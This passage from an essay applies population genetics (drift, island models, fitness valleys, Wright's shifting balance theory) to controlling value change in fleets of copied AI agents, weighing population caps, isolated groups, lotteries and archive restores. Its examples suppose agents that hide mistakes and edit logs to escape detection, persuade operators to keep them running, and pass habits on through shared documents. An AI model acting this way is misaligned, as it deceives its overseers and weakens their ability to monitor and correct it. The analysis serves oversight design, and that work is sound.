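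*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic objection. It asks who would be worse off if the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, since cultural selection would then be working as it should. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably cause widespread damage. The first point relies on the values of people living now and gives no reason to think better-adapted cultures are better in general.

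The same objection limits how far Hanson's argument applies to AI agents. He sees selection as protection because he wants cultures to last, while Hendrycks sees it as a threat because the agents that last may be selfish. Weaker selection among AI agents would cause the problem Hanson describes only if the most-copied agents were also the ones people had good reason to keep.

### When a tight cap would help

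A regulator can work out how sure they would have to be that customers favour a good value before rejecting a tight cap. Suppose the value raises or lowers an agent's rate of copying by 1%, new variants are rare, and a bad value does damage only while it lasts. By the odds formula, whether a population of 1,000 has the good value then depends on what customers favour, while for a population of ten it depends mostly on the source of new variants.

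If new variants gain and lose the value equally often, the cap of ten is better only when the regulator thinks customers are more likely to oppose the value than to favour it. If new variants lose the value ten times as often as they gain it, the cap is better only when the chance that customers favour it is below about 9%. If they gain it ten times as often as they lose it, the cap is better unless that chance is above about 91%.

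These thresholds do not apply if a single harmful takeover would do permanent damage, because the time until the first one matters more than the long-run average. The table gives the average number of generations before a successful harmful takeover begins, assuming one copy in 10,000 turns harmful.

| Effect of the harmful value on copying | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more copies | 9,600 | 1,000 |
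| 1% fewer copies | 10,500 | about 20 million |

With the cap, a harmful takeover comes about ten times later if customers favour the harmful value, but about 2,000 times sooner if they oppose it. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how long the population has to stay safe. With one generation a day, the population of ten has about a 30% chance of a harmful takeover starting within ten years, whichever way customers lean. For the population of 1,000, the chance is about 97% if customers favour the harmful value and far below 1% if they oppose it. Over ten years, the cap is therefore the better choice unless the regulator is at least 70% sure that customers oppose the harmful value.

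Over a century, the chance of a harmful takeover in the population of ten rises to about 97%. The cap is then better only if the chance that customers oppose the harmful value is below about 2%. Relying on drift could therefore be a sensible precaution for ten years, but it would almost certainly fail over a century.

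## Ways to arrange a cap that change the balance

The comparison between ten agents and 1,000 assumed that all agents in a population compete for the same places. A regulator could instead divide the agents into separate groups, fill free places by lottery, or regularly replace every agent with an archived copy. Nobody appears to have proposed these measures as ways to control value change in AI agents, so the only guides to their likely effects are the theory and biologists' experience with animals.

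| Arrangement | Population size N | Advantage s | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small population | Small | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Many isolated groups | Small within each group | Unchanged | Only within each group |
| Large population filled by lottery | Large | Zero, if the lottery is fair | Unchanged |
| Regular restoration from an archive | Any size | Matters only between restorations | Broken at each restoration |

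A single small population weakens selection, but it has few agents and usually ends up with one variant. Dividing a larger population avoids both problems, at least for a while.

### Isolated groups

Suppose a regulator allows 100 agents, split into ten groups of ten, and forbids copying between groups. N is then ten in each group, so a 1% advantage is effectively neutral even though there are 100 agents in total.

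If each group starts with five agents of variant A and five of B, and neither has an advantage, a group takes about 6.5 generations on average to become uniform. Each group is equally likely to end up with A or B, so the chance that all ten end up with the same variant is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The groups together therefore almost always keep both variants. A single population of 100 would eventually lose one of them, after about 69 generations on average.

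Zoos have a similar reason to divide their animals. Captivity favours animals that do well there, and their descendants generally do worse in the wild. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* (Chargé, Teplitsky and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small population adapts to captivity more slowly but loses genetic variety faster. Biologists therefore recommend splitting a captive population among institutions, so that each group adapts slowly while the groups together retain the variety. Theory and some experiments support this approach, but evidence from actual captive populations is extremely limited.

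Groups can diverge even when selection is strong. In an experiment described in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, 24 small and six large populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved for 500 generations from a single clone. The small populations differed significantly in fitness by the end, whether their food was simple or complex. Each had about 500,000 bacteria, far too many for drift to overwhelm a 1% advantage. The differences probably came from which helpful mutations happened to arise.

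### Exchange between groups

Sewall Wright's island model describes groups that are not fully isolated. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* uses a version in which each individual leaves its group with probability m at each step, and the leavers fill the vacated places at random. For AI agents, a move would correspond to an operator filling a free place with a copy from another group. A group of N agents then receives N × m newcomers per generation on average.

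Biologists measure how much the groups differ with a quantity called F_ST. One definition divides the chance that two members of the same group differ by the chance that two members of different groups differ, and subtracts the result from 1. F_ST is 0 if the groups are no different from each other, and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. *FST and genetic diversity in an island model with background selection* gives a formula for diploid organisms. Adapted to ten groups of agents with one set of weights each, and with m small, it becomes roughly

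F_ST ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.2Nm)

One newcomer per group every 20 generations gives an F_ST of 0.90, so the groups remain very different. One every two generations reduces it to 0.47, and five per generation to 0.08. *Mathematical constraints on FST* reports the same pattern in simulations at equivalent rates. For a given number of newcomers, group size makes no difference, because a larger group drifts more slowly but each newcomer makes up a smaller share of it.

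Exchange between groups also restores selection. Suppose A has a 1% advantage, the groups occasionally copy agents from each other at random, and each new variant takes over all ten groups or dies out before the next arises. An A agent copied into a B group is 1.09 times as likely to take over that group as a B agent copied into an A group. This difference compounds across the ten groups, so A is 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as likely to displace B as B is to displace A. Over the long run, A fills the population about 71% of the time, compared with 52% in isolated groups and 73% in a single population of 100.

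With one newcomer per group every 20 generations, even a neutral variant would typically need about 1,000 generations to either take over all ten groups or disappear from them. Rare exchange might therefore do little harm over a year but remove most of the benefit of isolation over a century.

The direction of copying also affects the balance. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (2023) models groups that grow, shrink to a small sample and exchange members at rates that differ by direction. As the title indicates, frequent exchange that runs mostly one way makes selection less effective. In an extreme case, nine companies copy their agents from a tenth, which never copies from them. The tenth company's ten agents eventually determine the variant in all 100 places. N is again ten, but the groups no longer differ from each other.

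### Crossing a fitness valley

Small groups with some exchange may also find combinations of traits that a single large population would rarely find. Suppose an agent that hides its mistakes leaves 5% fewer copies than an honest one, because its logs reveal the mistakes. An agent that edits its logs but admits its mistakes also leaves fewer copies. An agent that hides its mistakes and edits its logs escapes detection and leaves 50% more. Selection opposes each change on its own, so a population has to cross what biologists call a fitness valley to reach the combination.

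In a small population, the first harmful change can take over by luck, and the second can follow. An agent that only hides its mistakes has a 7.9% chance of taking over a group of ten, but only about a 0.03% chance of taking over a population of 100. If such agents arise equally often per copy, this first takeover happens about 250 times as often across ten groups of ten as in one population of 100.

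Large populations have a different route, stochastic tunnelling, in which the second change arises in one of the few agents that already have the first, and the combination spreads without the first change ever taking over by itself. Most of the population never enters the valley, as *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) points out. *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues, 2013) analyses this process in a Moran model, because two mutations together can start a cancer or make it resistant to drugs.

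Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, calculate which route is faster. If the first change is neutral, tunnelling becomes the main route above a population of about

N = 1 / √(μs)

where μ is the chance that a copy acquires the next change and s is the advantage of the combination. With μ at one in 10,000 and s at 1%, this is 1,000 agents. A cap below that size would change the usual route without closing off the destination.

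A divided population can cross a valley faster than an undivided one of the same total size. Each group makes its own attempts, and the first to succeed passes the combination to the others. In one simulation with seven groups, the whole population crossed 3.5 times as fast as an undivided population and 6.5 times as fast as a single isolated group. Exchange has to be rare enough that newcomers don't displace a group halfway across, but frequent enough to spread the combination once a group has it. The groups also have to be small enough for the first change to take over by drift. If they already cross by tunnelling, dividing the population doesn't speed up the crossing significantly.

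Even when splitting a population into groups speeds up a crossing, the wait can still be very long. Bitbol and Schwab estimate that splitting *E. coli* into 100 groups of 50,000 shortens the wait for one combination of mutations, the first of them neutral, from 2.4 billion cell divisions to 130 million. They assume that a given mutation arises in roughly one in 11 billion copies. The wait would be shorter for AI agents if useful changes arose far more often than that.

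### The dispute over Wright's theory

Wright believed that most adaptation worked somewhat like this. In his shifting balance theory, first set out in 1931, drift carries a small local population into a fitness valley, and selection then moves it up a new peak. Populations on higher peaks send out more migrants, who spread the better combination through the species. The theory influenced several founders of modern evolutionary biology and became a standard textbook topic.

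Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) concluded in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* that the theory was not an important explanation of adaptation. They accepted that drift can move a population between peaks, but the rate falls exponentially with the product of population size and the disadvantage in the valley, and is typically extremely small once that product exceeds ten. They also argued that populations often don't need drift to reach a higher peak. For example, birds with medium-sized bills may do badly where seeds are either small or large. But a population whose average bill is medium still includes birds with larger bills, and selection can favour these until the whole population has moved to the higher peak.

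Their strongest objections concern the final phase. Barriers between populations can keep a better combination from spreading beyond the place it arose, and a complex adaptation is hard to assemble from parts that evolved in different places. They found few observations that the theory explained better than ordinary selection did, and they thought Wright's claim that adaptations commonly arise this way was impossible to test.

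In 1998, Peck and colleagues replied that the final phase works under broader conditions than the critics allowed, and Wade and Goodnight replied by citing experiments on selection between groups. In one, breeders selected the cages whose hens laid the most eggs, and laying rose sharply over six generations. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000), in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, answered that the caged hens had mostly stopped injuring each other and that their laying had only recovered to nearly the level of unselected hens kept in individual cages. The experiment had no line in which breeders selected individual hens, so it could not show that selecting groups worked better. They added that evidence for each part of Wright's theory does not show that the whole process occurs, because selection, drift and migration have to be finely balanced.

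Later evidence has not clearly supported the theory. Chouteau and Angers (2012), in *Wright's Shifting Balance Theory and the Diversification of Aposematic Signals*, studied poison frogs in northern Peru whose warning colours differ between regions. In the zone between two colour types, predators exerted weaker selection and the frogs were more varied. Chouteau and Angers suggest that new colours may arise there by drift without much loss of fitness. If so, the frogs have only a shallow fitness valley to cross, and the case only weakly supports Wright's claims about deeper ones.

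Valleys may also be less of an obstacle than Wright supposed. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), reports that fitness landscapes with many peaks can still be broadly accessible. Servajean and Bitbol tested their models on eight experimentally measured landscapes. Larger populations generally reached a higher first peak, although in two landscapes an intermediate size did notably well.

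The critics have the stronger case about nature, but some of their objections apply less to AI agents. An operator who notices that one group performs better can copy its agents to every other group in an afternoon, so the final phase would be easy. However, a designer who makes all the changes at once has no valley to cross, as with the ten components of deception. Dividing a fleet is therefore riskiest when changes are small and blind and operators are free to copy the most successful group. Under those conditions, in the example of the hidden mistakes, drift could assemble the deception and selection could spread it.

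### Filling places by lottery

A lottery removes selection directly. Whenever an agent stops, the operator picks one of the running agents at random and copies it, regardless of how well it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologists A. C. and A. L. Hagedoorn described parents in 1921 as "chosen by fate", and a lottery would in fact choose them by chance. Because no trait then affects copying, s is zero, and the regulator can make N as large as it likes.

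Drift in a large lottery is slow. With 100,000 agents, the share of a variant that starts at 50% has a standard deviation of only about two percentage points after 100 generations. The variant would take about 69,000 generations on average to take over or disappear, or 190 years if agents run for a day. R. A. Fisher similarly objected to the Hagedoorns that random survival would remove variety too slowly to keep up with new mutations.

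Drift would stop if each agent left exactly one copy. Zoos approximate this by equalising family sizes, for example by culling eggs or offspring, as *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* describes. According to Chargé and colleagues, this could halve the rate of adaptation to captivity. Some adaptation would continue because siblings differ genetically, so selection still acts within families. Exact copies of an agent do not differ, so a rule of one copy each would remove all selection on the number of copies.

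Neither rule prevents biased variation from changing the population. Suppose all the agents start with a good value, one copy in 200 loses it, and one in 2,000 regains it. After 100 generations, about 61% of the agents would still have the value, and the share would keep falling towards 9%. A lottery does nothing to remove the damaged agents, so it has the same weakness as Muller's ratchet even in a population of 100,000.

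A lottery also has to be very fair. If only agents that pass a safety test can enter, and agents of one variant pass 0.1% more often than the others, selection would easily outweigh drift in a population of 100,000. Run length also matters, because an agent that persuades its operator to keep it running twice as long enters twice as many draws. A fair scheme would have to decide when agents stop without regard to their traits, perhaps by giving them all the same term.

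Operators would have strong reasons to refuse a lottery. Suppose one agent in a fleet of 1,000 gains an improvement that lets it do 50% more work. If operators copy agents in proportion to their work, the improvement has a one-in-three chance of spreading to the whole fleet, so it raises output by about 17% on average. In a lottery, the chance is one in a thousand and the average gain is 0.05%. Zoos can give up that gain because they want their animals to stay the same, but a company usually wants its agents to improve. A company that voluntarily accepted a lottery would also lose business to competitors that did not.

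As a compromise, operators could choose the weights for their performance and randomly choose the instructions that describe an agent's values. This would stop those instructions from spreading by hitchhiking on a successful set of weights. It would not affect values that training had built into the weights. Some instructions might also work so badly with the new weights that operators would want to overrule the random choice.

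### Restoring an archived copy

Drift and selection both need inherited differences. If an operator regularly shuts down every agent and restarts the fleet from one approved file, changes since the last restart are not passed on. Restarting the fleet this way at every replacement would stop both processes completely, whether it has ten agents or 100,000.

Longer intervals between restores allow some change to accumulate. A favoured variant takes roughly ln N / ln r generations to grow from one agent to half the population, if chance doesn't eliminate it early. In a fleet of 1,000, this is about 17 generations for a 50% advantage and almost 700 for a 1% advantage. If agents run for a day and the operator restores the fleet every week, a variant with a 50% advantage would typically reach only about 2% of the fleet before the restore removed it. If one copy in 200 randomly lost a value, about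 3% of the agents would be affected by the end of the week.

Restoration also undoes improvements. A support agent that had learned to recognise a new kind of fraud would lose that ability along with any bad habits. Zoos can use frozen sperm to bring back genes from animals that were less adapted to captivity, but this has a similar problem. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* warns that the sperm may not remain viable and that the source population may evolve in the meantime, leaving the offspring poorly matched to the place where they are released. A saved agent can last indefinitely if somebody maintains the file, but after two years it may be unsuited to current software, laws and methods of fraud.

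The operator could add useful lessons to the archive after checking them, but people would then be selecting among possible archives, as they do with any other model release. Restoration therefore controls only what happens between versions, and the people who approve the versions still choose among them.

A flaw in the original is the most serious problem. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that the file is the one the operator approved, but not that the agent's values are good. Suppose the archived agent does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. A fleet of 1,000 agents doing 100 tasks each per day would then cause about one disaster a day, and every restoration would bring the flaw back. In an ordinary population, a variant without the flaw might arise and spread.

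Using several archives would make a shared flaw less likely. If ten groups each had their own archive, and each archive independently had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten were flawed would be one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 65%, so this arrangement is best suited to preventing dangers that become serious only when most agents fail together. The archives would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if they come from one developer or were derived from the same data.

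Finally, restoring the files does not erase what agents have left elsewhere. An agent might write advice in a shared document, and its restored successors might read it and pick up the first agent's habit. The archive was supposed to prevent this inheritance, but it would continue through the document unless the operator also cleared or checked what new agents read.
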